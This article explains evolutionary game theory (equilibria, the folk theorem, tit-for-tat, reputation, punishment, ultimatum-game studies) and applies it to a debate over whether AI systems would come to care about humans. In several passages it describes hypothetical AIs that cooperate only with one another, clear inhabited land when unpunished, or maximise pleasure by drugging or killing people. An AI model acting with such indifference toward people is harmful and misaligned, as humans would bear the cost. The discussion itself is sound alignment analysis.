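# Game-theoretic equilibria, human cultural norms, and whether they would make AI systems care about humans

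## The question and the terms it depends on

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each party gets depends on what the others do. Evolutionary game theory applies it to whole populations, in which behaviours that succeed spread and the rest die out. Researchers have used both to explain many human customs, including fair dealing, promise-keeping and the punishment of cheats, as equilibria, which are patterns of behaviour in which nobody gains by being the only one to change. These explanations do not depend on people being kind, so some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect them to apply to machines too. If they are right, advanced AI systems would find cooperation worthwhile much as humans did, and humans might be safe among them. Others accept this account of human customs but reject extending it to AI.

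### An exchange in 2025

Both positions appear in a short exchange of comments under an online post by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at Astera. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) discusses how one might give good motives to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. Part of the difficulty is what such a system would do in a situation unlike any it had met before. Byrnes suggests that a human would think it over and keep consulting innate social instincts, while an AGI might form a preference almost at random.

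Beren Millidge, commenting as beren, disagreed with Byrnes. The commenter's profile lists as his own the blog where Millidge (2026) published *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, a keynote address on a closely related theme. Millidge replied that much of the morality that matters for AI comes from culture, and that instinct is only one of culture's sources. The others are "game-theoretic equilibria which promote cooperation even among selfish agents" and explicit reasoning, which extends people's instincts to cases they never covered. His example of such reasoning is utilitarianism, the doctrine that one should promote everyone's welfare impartially. He says that very few people had this idea before the 18th century, and that some now feel its pull viscerally. He adds that slavery troubled almost nobody until the same period, although owners saw the suffering of slaves every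 day. His point concerns the people who had the power to stop slavery, since the slaves presumably objected. Language models can learn this culture from what people have written, and Millidge would rather have the world ruled by a being with the morals of Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, than by a human picked at random.

He had expressed this idea earlier in *All of beren's Comments + Replies*, where, writing as beren, he traced human values to a long process of social construction shaped by both innate drives and the game-theoretic demands of keeping large groups going.

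Byrnes agreed that equilibria are relevant to why human cultures are as they are, and that they might also help after AGI arrives, provided at least some AGIs care about humans intrinsically. But he argued that equilibria would not make AGIs care about humans if the AGIs did not already. He also disputed the account of culture. In his view, people absorb culture because innate drives make them want to, and they most readily absorb the habits of people they look up to. If he is right, a mind without such drives could learn every human norm and not want to follow any of them. Byrnes considers today's language models basically fine because they learned by imitating human writing. He worries about later systems that rely less on imitation or don't use it at all.

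Neither man doubts that equilibria help hold human cooperation together. They disagree about whether anything in that process could produce care for humans in a mind that started without it. To see what is at stake, we need to define the terms more exactly.

### Games, equilibria, conventions and norms

A *game*, in the technical sense, consists of players, the strategies open to each of them, and payoffs. A *strategy* is a full plan of what a player will do in every situation that the game may bring. A *payoff* is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome. Two drivers who approach each other on a narrow road play a very simple game. Each can keep left or keep right, and they pass safely only if both make the same choice. Suppose that each values a safe passage at 1 and a collision at 0 (the exact numbers do not matter, only their order):

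| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **You keep left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **You keep right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The number before the comma is your payoff, and the number after it is the other driver's.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Let uᵢ be player i's payoff, sᵢ that player's strategy and s₋ᵢ everyone else's strategies. The set is an equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy tᵢ, uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ). "Both keep left" is an equilibrium because a driver who switches alone goes from a payoff of 1 to 0, and "both keep right" is one for the same reason. In a third equilibrium, each driver chooses a side by tossing a fair coin. Either side then has an expected payoff of ½, so neither driver can gain by changing. This equilibrium is unstable, because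 if traffic leans even slightly to one side, that side becomes the better choice for everybody.

The definition doesn't specify which equilibrium a group will end up in. That depends on history, accident or a deliberate push, and the process is called *equilibrium selection*. For example, Sweden drove on the left until 1967, when the government moved the whole country to the right on a single day, a change no individual could have made alone.

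The definition also doesn't guarantee that an equilibrium is good. Joel Leibo, in the talk *AGI-Complete Evaluation*, imagines a society in an equilibrium that gives each side a payoff of 2, in a game that also has one equilibrium with payoffs of 1 and another with payoffs of 3. AI can make some action much easier. If the present equilibrium depended on that action being difficult, it may no longer hold, and the society could move to the worse equilibrium or the better one. This matters for any hope that rests on equilibria, because an equilibrium holds relative to a set of payoffs, and a technology that changes the payoffs can remove it.

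A *convention* is an equilibrium that people keep to because others do, even though another equilibrium would have worked as well. Driving on the left in Britain is a convention. It needs little enforcement because driving on the wrong side is dangerous for the driver. A *norm* is a shared rule that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of breaches. In a traffic jam, for example, a driver who speeds along the hard shoulder gets home earlier at other people's expense. Most drivers stay off it, partly because they expect others to do the same and to be angry with anyone who doesn't. If the payoffs include that anger and the possible fine, staying in lane can be an equilibrium too.

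A driver does not have to care about the other drivers in any of these cases, but could. Game theory does not assume that players are selfish, although many people think it does. Payoffs represent whatever a player values, so a driver who would hate to hurt a stranger has different payoffs from one who would not mind. Most of the analysis takes the payoffs as given and works out what the players will do. Explaining how they came to have those values requires a further theory, of learning or of evolution.

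### Three outcomes that the debate runs together

A prediction that AI systems will be "cooperative" may mean that they will cooperate with one another, that humans will in fact be protected, or that AI systems will value human welfare for its own sake. Each of these outcomes can occur without the other two.

Machines might cooperate with one another and leave humans out. In the discussion under Millidge's *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, one commenter imagines an economy and society of machines with working equivalents of trust, reputation, coalitions and even affection, and sees no good reason to be confident that these would extend to people. The commenter compares such machines to corporations, whose reputations and agreements are useful to the humans around them, but says a world containing only corporations would be dead. Another commenter points to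 how humans, who cooperate well with one another, have treated other species. Millidge grants that cooperation among AI systems "doesn't have to involve humans".

Protection can also arise when the powerful neither care about those they protect nor cooperate much with each other. The strip of land between North and South Korea has become a refuge for rare cranes because two hostile armies, neither of which is there to protect the birds, keep nearly everyone out. Something similar might hold for people under competing powers. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI used evolutionary game theory to argue that equilibria that preserve citizens' welfare can emerge under certain conditions, one of which is that only two states are competing. Such an equilibrium would not require either state to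 care about its citizens, but the conditions are restrictive.

Existing institutions might also keep people safe from AI systems that do not care about humans. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects AI systems to behave much like genetically engineered humans of superior intelligence, who he thinks would work largely within existing institutions rather than overthrow them. AI systems that did so would leave people safe as long as those institutions protect people.

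Less intuitively, an AI system could care about people without protecting them. Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, describes a system whose only social drive is a wish that people feel pleasure and not displeasure. If nothing else restrained it, such a system might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, or kill us all and fill the universe with whatever matter feels the most bliss. One could object that this system does not really value what is good for people, because welfare is more than pleasure. Even a system with a better idea of human welfare might lose to rivals that don't share its concern for people. Joe Carlsmith has given a talk on whether good values can compete even after engineers have solved technical alignment, meaning they have learned to give AI systems the goals they intend. Two powerful systems that both cared about people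 might also fight over what is good for people, and harm them in the process.

### Three kinds of motive

Behaviour alone does not reveal which outcome one is looking at, since the same helpful act can have quite different motives behind it.

*Intrinsic concern* means valuing another's welfare for its own sake. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* isolates it with a thought experiment. On each of several days, an all-powerful being called Omega offers Byrnes a button that would harm intelligent aliens so far away that no signal could ever pass between them and us. On the first day, pressing the button puts an annoying speck of dust in one alien's eye and saves 100,000 humans from HIV, and Byrnes presses it. The bargains get worse, and by the tenth day the button would vaporise a planet of billions of peaceful aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse. He refuses,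 and he expects that most people would too. Nobody will ever know what he chose, and the aliens cannot thank him, trade with him or take revenge, so no equilibrium between him and them can explain the refusal. He says he refuses because the thought of their suffering is itself unpleasant to him.

*Instrumental cooperation* means helping others, or not harming them, because doing so serves some further goal. A driver who stays off the hard shoulder only to avoid a fine is cooperating instrumentally, and would drive on it if they knew the cameras were broken.

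*Habitual cooperation* is instrumental cooperation that follows a learned rule of thumb instead of being recalculated each time. Millidge thinks that much of ordinary morality began this way. In his account, rules such as the ban on theft are compressed results of the game theory, since stealing usually goes badly for the thief and nobody has time to work out the exceptions. He calls such rules "amortised", a computing term for work done once and then reused. Byrnes, in a reply to the keynote, objects that Millidge applies the word to two different things, and would keep it for rules that an agent has worked out during its own lifetime. As an example, Byrnes says he used one type of appointment calendar for five years without thinking about it, then switched after someone recommended another and he thought it over for a bit. He does not expect to give up things he values for their own sake,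 such as friendship, so easily.

Habit can become concern, and Byrnes gives himself as an example. In an earlier discussion with beren, he says that his social drives and the situations he has been in led him to think it good to act with integrity, and that he now values integrity in itself. He feels some motivation to act on it even when he is certain he will not get caught, though he admits it is not always enough. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether the same could happen in an AI system.

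Concern for humans and enforcement can lead an AI system to the same act. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system would gain 5 by clearing land on which people live, and that the people would lose 8. Let the system's payoff be its own gain plus w times the change in human welfare, where w measures how much it cares. If w = 0, clearing the land is worth 5 and the system goes ahead. If w = 1, clearing is worth 5 − 8 = −3 and it holds back, as it would for any w above 5/8. Now suppose that w = 0 but other parties impose a penalty of 6 on any system that clears inhabited land. Clearing is then worth 5 − 6 = −1, so the system holds back even though it doesn't care about the people. An observer couldn't distinguish this system from the caring one by their behavior unless the penalty were removed, in which case only the system that doesn't care would clear the land.

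In these terms, Byrnes's claim is that equilibria can supply the penalty but cannot raise w above zero. His proviso also makes sense, because somebody must have a reason to impose the penalty, and if humans are too weak to impose it, an AI system that cares about them would have a reason to do so.

### Where the views part

Three views dominate the debate. Millidge thinks that competition among many AI systems of roughly equal strength could produce cooperative values, some of which humans would recognise as their own. Barnett and others expect law and trade to protect humans whatever AI systems want. Byrnes thinks that equilibria cannot make an AI system care about humans, and that its designers have to make it care in some other way.

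These views conflict on four questions. Does selection produce real concern, or only calculated cooperation? Does cooperation last when one side cannot retaliate? Would the norms among AI systems also cover humans? And how much can we infer about later systems from the conduct of today's, which learned much of their behaviour from human writing?

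## How self-interested agents can come to keep cooperative norms

Millidge's claim that equilibria promote cooperation even among selfish agents draws on half a century of work by game theorists and biologists. Much of that work starts from a simple game called the prisoner's dilemma.

### One round and many rounds

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. Conitzer, in *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don’t Resemble Us*, gives the game these payoffs:

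| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **You defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists label the four payoffs T = 3 (the temptation to defect on a cooperator), R = 2 (the reward when both cooperate), P = 1 (the punishment when both defect) and S = 0 (the sucker's payoff, for cooperating with a defector). Defecting is better whatever the other player does, because 3 is more than 2 and 1 is more than 0. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to defect, though both would get 2 if they both cooperated. Equivalently, each player starts with 1, and a player who cooperates gives up 1 so that the other gains 2.

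Players can get stuck like this even when they want nearly the same thing. In another of Conitzer's examples, two agents each provide part of a service, and the overall quality is that of the worse part. Both care mainly about overall quality, but each has a slight incentive to be the one who does less. If both provide quality 100, each gets a payoff of 111. If one drops to 90, that agent gets 112 and the other gets 90. The other then does best by dropping to 80, and so on until both provide nothing and get 11 each.

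Players can do better in a *repeated game*, in which the same players meet repeatedly and can reward or punish each other for what they did in earlier rounds. The *discount factor*, δ, is the weight a player gives the next round relative to the current one, from 0 (no weight) to 1 (equal weight). It can represent the player's patience or the chance that there will be a next round.

Suppose that both players use a strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect forever. A player who keeps cooperating gets R in every round, which is worth R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

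R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2.

With δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 20 and defecting is worth 3 + 9 = 12. With δ = 0.3, cooperating is worth about 2.9 and defecting about 3.4, so the threat does not deter defection. If δ is the chance of another round, the threshold of 1/2 means the players need to expect an average of only two rounds.

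The result depends on P as well as on patience. If P were 1.8 instead of 1, the threshold would rise to about 0.83. If P were 2 or more, no amount of patience would sustain cooperation, because retaliation can't deter a player who does at least as well without the other's cooperation.

### The folk theorem

The repeated game has many equilibria besides grim trigger, including one in which both players always defect. The general result is known as the folk theorem because it circulated among game theorists before anyone published it. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) states it and proves a stronger version.

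The theorem depends on each player's *punishment payoff*, which is the most a player can get when the others retaliate as hard as they can. In the prisoner's dilemma above it is 1, because a player who always defects gets at least 1 and the other player can prevent anything more by defecting too. According to the folk theorem, if some pattern of play gives each player an average payoff above their punishment payoff, and the players are patient enough, then some Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game yields the same averages. The proof uses the same idea as grim trigger. Everyone follows the pattern, and if one player departs from it, the others hold that player to the punishment payoff forever.

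Many of these equilibria are unfair. Suppose Ann always cooperates, while Bob repeatedly cooperates for two rounds and defects in the third. Ann averages (2 + 2 + 0)/3, or about 1.33, and Bob averages (2 + 2 + 3)/3, or about 2.33. This can be an equilibrium because both get more than the 1 they would get from mutual defection. If Ann refuses to accept Bob's defections, he defects forever and she gets 1 per round, so if she is patient, she prefers to be exploited.

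In the basic version of the theorem, the punishers may not want to carry out the punishment. They do in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is the best reply to a defector, but in other games punishing may hurt the punisher more than the culprit. Players could threaten to punish anyone who fails to punish, and then anyone who fails to punish that person, but in some games each punishment would have to be harsher than the last. Punishments can't grow without limit if players discount the future, because the later rounds of a long punishment hardly matter to them. Fudenberg and Maskin solve this for two players by having both punish each other for a fixed number of rounds and then return to cooperation. If either stops early, the punishment starts over. With three or more players, the others punish the culprit for a while and afterwards receive slightly more than before as a reward. This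 works only if the group can reward the punishers without rewarding the culprit equally, so it fails in an example where all three players always receive the same payoff.

The players also need to be uncertain when the game will end. If everyone knows which round of the prisoner's dilemma is the last, nobody has a reason to cooperate in it. Since both players will defect in the last round whatever happens, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Yet people often do cooperate in long games with a known end. One explanation that Fudenberg and Maskin discuss is that each player suspects, perhaps only slightly, that the other is "crazy" and will punish or reward even when it is no longer in their interest. This can be enough to keep rational players cooperating until near the end. But the outcome depends on the kind of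 craziness they suspect, and varying it can again produce almost any outcome.

Finally, punishing cheaters requires information about who cheated. Business partners may see only their joint profit and not how hard each has worked. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin, 1994) extends the theorem to such cases, provided that one player's cheating has different statistical effects from another's. If laziness by either partner lowered profits in exactly the same way, low profits wouldn't show which partner was to blame. Players may also learn of a defection only after a delay. Conitzer and Catherine Moon studied such delays in repeated games on random networks, and Conitzer reports that the results switched abruptly between complete cooperation and complete defection as the conditions changed.

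The folk theorem shows that selfish players can sustain cooperation, but it gives no reason to expect that they will, because by the same theorem they can also sustain Ann's bad bargain and many others. To find out what tends to happen, researchers had to study how players choose strategies and how strategies spread.

### Tit-for-tat

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited specialists to submit computer programs for a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which he later described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He received 14 entries and added a program that chose at random. Every program played every other for 200 rounds. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport won with the shortest program, tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with games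 of uncertain length. He received 62 entries, many from people who had studied the first result and tried to improve on it. Rapoport resubmitted tit-for-tat and won again.

Axelrod attributed this success to four features of tit-for-tat: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates at once, it forgives as soon as the other player cooperates again, and it is easy to understand. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent in a single match, but it won on total points because it scored well with many different partners, while more aggressive programs did badly against one another.

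How well a strategy does depends on which other strategies it meets, so the tournaments did not show that tit-for-tat is best in general. Axelrod calculated that a more forgiving program, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had submitted it. When the biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, it finished twenty-fourth. Tit-for-tat also does badly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates for that, and they take turns defecting until another accident. With the payoffs above, each then averages about 1.5 instead of 2.

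### From players to populations

Evolutionary game theory needs only that successful strategies spread, whether because their users leave more offspring or because others copy them. Players no longer have to work out what is best for them. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973), by John Maynard Smith and George Price, introduced the theory's central concept, the *evolutionarily stable strategy*, which, once common in a population, cannot be displaced by a rare alternative. Let E(s, t) be the payoff of using strategy s against strategy t. Strategy s is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative t, either E(s, s) > E(t, s), or the two are equal and E(s, t) > E(t, t). In other words, a newcomer must do worse than the established strategy does against the established strategy or, if it does equally well, must do worse than the established strategy does against newcomers.

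Tit-for-tat fails this strict test even when players are patient. In a population of tit-for-tat players, someone who always cooperates does exactly as well as everyone else, because nobody ever defects. Players who always cooperate can then become common by chance, which lets defectors exploit them.

To follow a population over time, researchers use the *replicator equation*:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

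Here xᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy i, fᵢ is that strategy's average payoff, and f̄ is the average payoff of the whole population. A strategy's share grows when its payoff is above average. Gintis (2001) explains in *The Puzzle of Prosociality* that economists also use this equation to model culture, where it describes people moving from norms with lower payoffs to norms with higher ones.

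In a one-round prisoner's dilemma with random partners, the equation predicts that cooperation will die out. If a share x of the population cooperates, cooperators average 2x and defectors average 3x + (1 − x) = 1 + 2x, so defectors always earn 1 more. If almost everyone cooperates at first, selection lowers the average payoff from about 2 to 1 as defectors take over.

The *stag hunt* has a different structure. If two hunters both go after a stag, they catch it and each gets 4. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0. Either hunter can instead catch a hare without help and get 3.

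| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **You hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **You hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If a share x of the population hunts stag, a stag hunter averages 4x and a hare hunter always gets 3. The replicator equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4x − 3), so stag hunting spreads only when x is above 3/4. For example, stag hunters average 3.2 when they make up 80 percent of the population, so their share grows, but at 70 percent they average 2.8 and their share shrinks. Both strategies are evolutionarily stable, so a population of hare hunters will keep hunting hare even though everyone would be better off if they all switched to stag.

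The philosopher Brian Skyrms argues in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (2004) that the stag hunt is a better model of the social contract than the prisoner's dilemma, partly because repeating the prisoner's dilemma turns it into a stag hunt. Suppose that δ = 0.9 and that people choose between tit-for-tat and always defecting. Two tit-for-tat players get 20 each in total, and two defectors get 10 each. When the two types meet, the defector gets 12 and the other player 9. Each strategy is now the best reply to itself. Tit-for-tat spreads once more than 1/9 of the population uses it, because 20x + 9(1 − x) is then greater than 12x + 10(1 − x). With δ = 0.6, the share would have to be more than 2/3. Patience therefore makes it easier for cooperation to start, but some people must already be using tit-for-tat before it can spread.

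### Reputation among strangers

Tit-for-tat works only when the same two players meet repeatedly, but people in large societies regularly deal with strangers. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) models how cooperation might survive among strangers. Players meet in random pairs, and one member of each pair can give up an amount c to give the other a larger benefit b. Each player has a public score that starts at zero, rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when the player refuses. Each player's strategy is a number k, and the player helps anyone whose score is at least k.

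The simulation had 100 players. Helping lowered the helper's payoff by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1. Each generation had 125 encounters between pairs of players, so the same two players almost never met twice, and each player had only 2.5 encounters per lifetime on average. Players left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. After 166 generations, every player had the strategy k = 0, which means helping anyone who has helped at least as often as they have refused.

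People often do not know a stranger's record. Nowak and Sigmund show that cooperation requires q > c/b, where q is the probability of knowing it, c is what the helper gives up, and b is what the recipient gains. Roughly, someone who refuses to help saves c now but loses b later if the next potential helper has heard about the refusal, so the expected loss is qb. If the helper gives up 1 and the recipient gains 5, people need to know the records of more than one stranger in five.

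Reputation did not sustain cooperation permanently, though. When Nowak and Sigmund let one offspring in a thousand adopt a random strategy, the population cycled endlessly. Players who helped everyone gradually replaced those who discriminated, since there was hardly anyone to discriminate against. Defectors then came back to exploit the players who helped everyone, until discriminating players drove the defectors out again. Cooperation was more robust when defectors tried to invade more often, presumably because frequent invasions kept the discriminating players common.

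The scoring rule also takes a point from a player who refuses to help a notorious cheat, just as it does from one who refuses to help someone generous. Players therefore damage their own reputations by discriminating. Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein pointed this out in *Evolution of Cooperation through Indirect Reciprocity* (2001) and favoured an older rule under which refusing to help a cheat doesn't harm a player's reputation. That rule works better, but it requires people to know why someone refused, which is harder to find out than whether they did.

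### Who pays for punishment

Refusing to help a cheat works well between two people but badly in a group that shares something. Suppose that 20 villagers maintain an irrigation channel. A day's work takes effort worth 1 unit to the worker and produces benefits worth 3 units, which all 20 share equally, so the worker gets back 0.15. Each villager is therefore 0.85 units better off shirking than working. The others could stop working in response, but that would hurt everyone who did work. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson found in *The Evolution of Reciprocity in Sizable Groups* (1988) that this kind of reciprocity is unlikely to evolve in large groups.

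The villagers could instead fine the shirker. With any fine above 0.85, a villager does better by working than by shirking. The philosopher Chandra Sripada argues that this kind of punishment explains how people come to comply with moral norms, and that the popular explanation, reciprocity, is deeply implausible.

But punishing takes time and can be dangerous. If a punisher loses 0.2 for each shirker, villagers who work and leave the punishing to others do better than those who punish. As these villagers multiply, punishment disappears and shirking returns. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem. Sometimes punishers benefit enough personally to make up for the loss. Even then, according to a result that Henrich and Boyd (2001) cite, punishment can become only modestly common, because a few punishers are enough to keep the others working.

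People could punish those who don't punish, then those who don't punish the non-punishers, and so on. Henrich and Boyd think this looks like a mathematical trick. They propose instead that people have a slight tendency to copy what most people around them do. Each further level has fewer offenders, so people lose less by punishing them. At some level, the loss is so small that even a weak tendency to conform outweighs it. Once people punish reliably at that level, others are better off punishing at the level below, and so on down to cooperation itself.

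Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, rely on a similar fact. In the village, a worker is 0.85 worse off than an unpunished shirker, however many shirkers there are. A worker who punishes is also worse off than one who doesn't, but only when there is someone to punish. When shirking is rare, this second disadvantage nearly vanishes, so mild competition between groups can be enough to preserve punishment.

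That helps to keep punishment going but not to start it, when nearly everyone shirks and a lone punisher would have to take on all of them. But people seldom punish alone. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, model players who first signal that they are willing to punish, then punish only if enough others signal too. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* explains that punishing harms each punisher less as more join in. A few such players in a large population lose little while they wait for a group with enough of them to punish.

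Fines may also be unnecessary where people know one another's reputations. *Indirect reciprocity provides a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2009) compares costly punishment, in which people give up some of their own payoff to harm a defector, with refusing to help the defector. In most of the cases examined, the population did better without costly punishment.

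Another answer, from Bowles and Gintis's *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, is that many people are disposed to punish even when it leaves them worse off overall. If so, the punishers are not purely self-interested, and we still have to explain where their disposition came from.

### Assortment

In all the population models above, partners meet at random. With *assortment*, players meet others of their own type more often than they would by chance. Skyrms emphasized its effects in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996). Suppose that in the one-round prisoner's dilemma each player meets someone of the same type with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population, where x is the share of cooperators. Cooperators then average 2r + (1 − r)2x, and defectors average r + (1 − r)(1 + 2x). The difference is 2r − 1, so cooperation spreads whenever r is above 1/2, even though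 partners never meet again.

The number 1/2 was also the threshold for δ under grim trigger, and Nowak and Sigmund's condition gives the same number for a cost c of 1 and a benefit b of 2. Martin Nowak points out the pattern in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006): the chance of meeting again, the chance of knowing a partner's record and the degree of relatedness between partners must each exceed c/b. The condition on relatedness is Hamilton's rule, which biologists use to explain why animals help their kin. In each case, a cooperator must be likely enough to benefit from cooperation in turn, or at least to benefit others of the same kind.

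Assortment also helps cooperation get started. In the stag hunt, r = 1/2 lowers the share of stag hunters needed from 3/4 to 1/2, and with r above 3/4 even the first few stag hunters do better than hare hunters. Among humans, much assortment comes from people choosing their partners. *The moral consequences of social selection* describes the biologist Richard Alexander's theory that people prefer generous partners for marriage and foraging, so generous people often end up with one another. Similarly, in Skyrms's simulations of players who learn whom to visit, stag hunters soon seek each other out, and stag hunting tends to win if players can change partners more easily than strategies.

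The same choice of partners leaves some people out. Nobody has a reason to seek out a partner who has nothing to offer.

### Almost any rule can be stable

Punishment can sustain a rule whether or not the rule is a good one. Boyd and Richerson showed this in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992). They considered people who obey a rule, punish those who break it, and punish those who fail to punish. If punishment is severe enough, this strategy is evolutionarily stable, whatever the rule is.

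Suppose that a village requires everyone to wear a heavy ceremonial coat in summer. The discomfort lowers the wearer's payoff by 1 a day and the coat benefits nobody, but anyone who leaves it off, or who overlooks a neighbour who does, faces a penalty of 3. A villager who breaks the rule alone gains 1 and loses 3, so everybody complies and the penalties are almost never needed. The rule could last for centuries, although every villager would be better off without it. Duelling among European gentlemen had a somewhat similar structure, since a man who declined a challenge could lose his standing even with people who disliked the custom. Gintis reached a related result in a model that combines genes and culture, where norms can be stable even if they reduce the payoffs of both the individual and the group.

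This makes it much easier to explain why human norms are stable, but harder to explain their content. If punishment could equally well sustain a rule against theft, a rule about coats or a rule that one caste must serve another, then being an equilibrium doesn't explain why people have one norm and not another. The stability of a future society's norms also wouldn't show that they were good for its members, let alone for anyone else.

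### How groups end up with one equilibrium

Researchers have given three main accounts of equilibrium selection. The economist Peyton Young, in *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), relies on chance. In his model, people usually choose the best reply to what they have seen others do, but occasionally they make a mistake or try something new. Enough simultaneous mistakes can move the population from one equilibrium to another. If mistakes are rare, then over a very long period the population spends nearly all its time in the equilibrium that is hardest to leave this way, which Young calls *stochastically stable*.

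In the stag hunt, random mistakes make a population more likely to end up hunting hare, which is safe, than hunting stag, which would be best for everybody. Take a population of 20, in which hunting stag is the better choice only if more than 15 people do it. Six simultaneous mistakes are enough to switch a population of stag hunters to hare, but switching a population of hare hunters to stag takes 16. If each person errs independently once in a hundred rounds, six or more errors happen together about once in 30 million rounds, while 16 or more will in practice never happen. Even the easier change could take longer than most societies last, so where a group began may matter more than where it would eventually end up.

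Competition between groups may favour better equilibria. Each villager gets 4 in a village of stag hunters and 3 in a village of hare hunters. If richer villages grow faster, win more wars or attract more imitators, stag hunting can spread from village to village, even though it could never have spread within one. Punishment and conformity help by keeping each group at its own equilibrium, which preserves the differences that selection between groups acts on. Without them, migration and selfish behaviour soon erase those differences, which is why biologists have long doubted that such selection has much effect. Richerson et al. (2003) hold that heritable variation at any level above the individual should be called group selection, and in their theory of human cooperation much of the relevant variation is cultural.

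Competition between groups removes rules that seriously harm a group, as the coats would if they did enough harm. But it favours whatever helps one group against another, which may include aggression towards outsiders. It also requires many groups and enough time for some of them to fail.

The third account is that people use shared ideas of fairness to choose an equilibrium. Ken Binmore, an economist and philosopher, argues in *Natural Justice* (2005) that fairness norms evolved because they let people agree on one of many equilibria without a fight. Ann and Bob, for example, could settle on either 2 each or 1.33 for her and 2.33 for him. They might ask which split they would accept if neither knew whether they would be Ann or Bob. They would choose equal shares, which also give the larger total. Binmore thinks people reason this way because their ancestors had to share food and insure one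 another against bad luck in hunting.

Binmore took the thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls but dropped the assumption that people will keep the agreement once they learn who they are. In Binmore's version, they will keep it only if it is an equilibrium of the game they are actually playing. Fairness could protect Ann from Bob's third round because she could make him worse off if she stopped cooperating. If she couldn't, equal shares would not be one of the equilibria they could choose from.

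## How well equilibria explain the norms people actually have

If norms are equilibria, similar people could settle on very different rules in different places. The rules should last once adopted, and people should punish those who break them. People should also stop being generous when nobody can reward or punish them for it. Experiments and ethnographic records mostly support the predictions about variety, stability and punishment. But people often give when they have nothing to gain, and some moral changes are hard to explain in terms of anyone's payoffs.

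### Bargaining in fifteen small-scale societies

In the *ultimatum game*, played once and anonymously, a proposer receives some money and offers a share to a responder. If the responder accepts, each keeps their share; otherwise, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible. But university students usually offer half, and they refuse offers of 20% about half the time.

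Students might not be typical, however. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *In Search of Homo Economicus*, describe how 12 field researchers took the game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, with stakes of a day or two's wages. A fuller report by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective*, covers 564 pairs of players. Six of the societies show how much they differed:

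| Society | Average offer | Offers refused | Daily life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 | Little cooperation outside the family |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 13 of 55 | Hunters share meat for fear of gossip and ostracism |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 | Families mostly provide for themselves |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 | A large gift puts the recipient in debt |
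| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 0 of 51 | Hunters leave their kill at the edge of camp for others to share out |
| Lamalera (Indonesia) | 57% | 4 of 20, all invented by the experimenter | Large crews hunt whales together |

Minimum offers were not common in any society, although responders in about half the societies accepted nearly everything, as self-interest predicts. The researchers think that players asked themselves which familiar situation the game resembled. The Gnau and the Au, another people of Papua New Guinea, refused offers above half about as often as offers below it. In both societies, someone who accepts a gift has to repay it when the giver chooses.

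Thomas and Veldhuis's *Learning to Trust Machines That Learn* describes a similar finding by the anthropologist Lee Cronk, who ran a game among Maasai people in Kenya. One player could give money to another, Cronk multiplied the gift, and the recipient could return some of it. Most players gave about half of what they had. When Cronk called it an *osotua* game, after a Maasai relationship in which people give only to those in need, players gave less and returned less. Similarly, a low offer in the ultimatum game need not be a sign of selfishness. An article in Evonomics argues that people in small-scale societies who offer little are favouring their family and local network over strangers.

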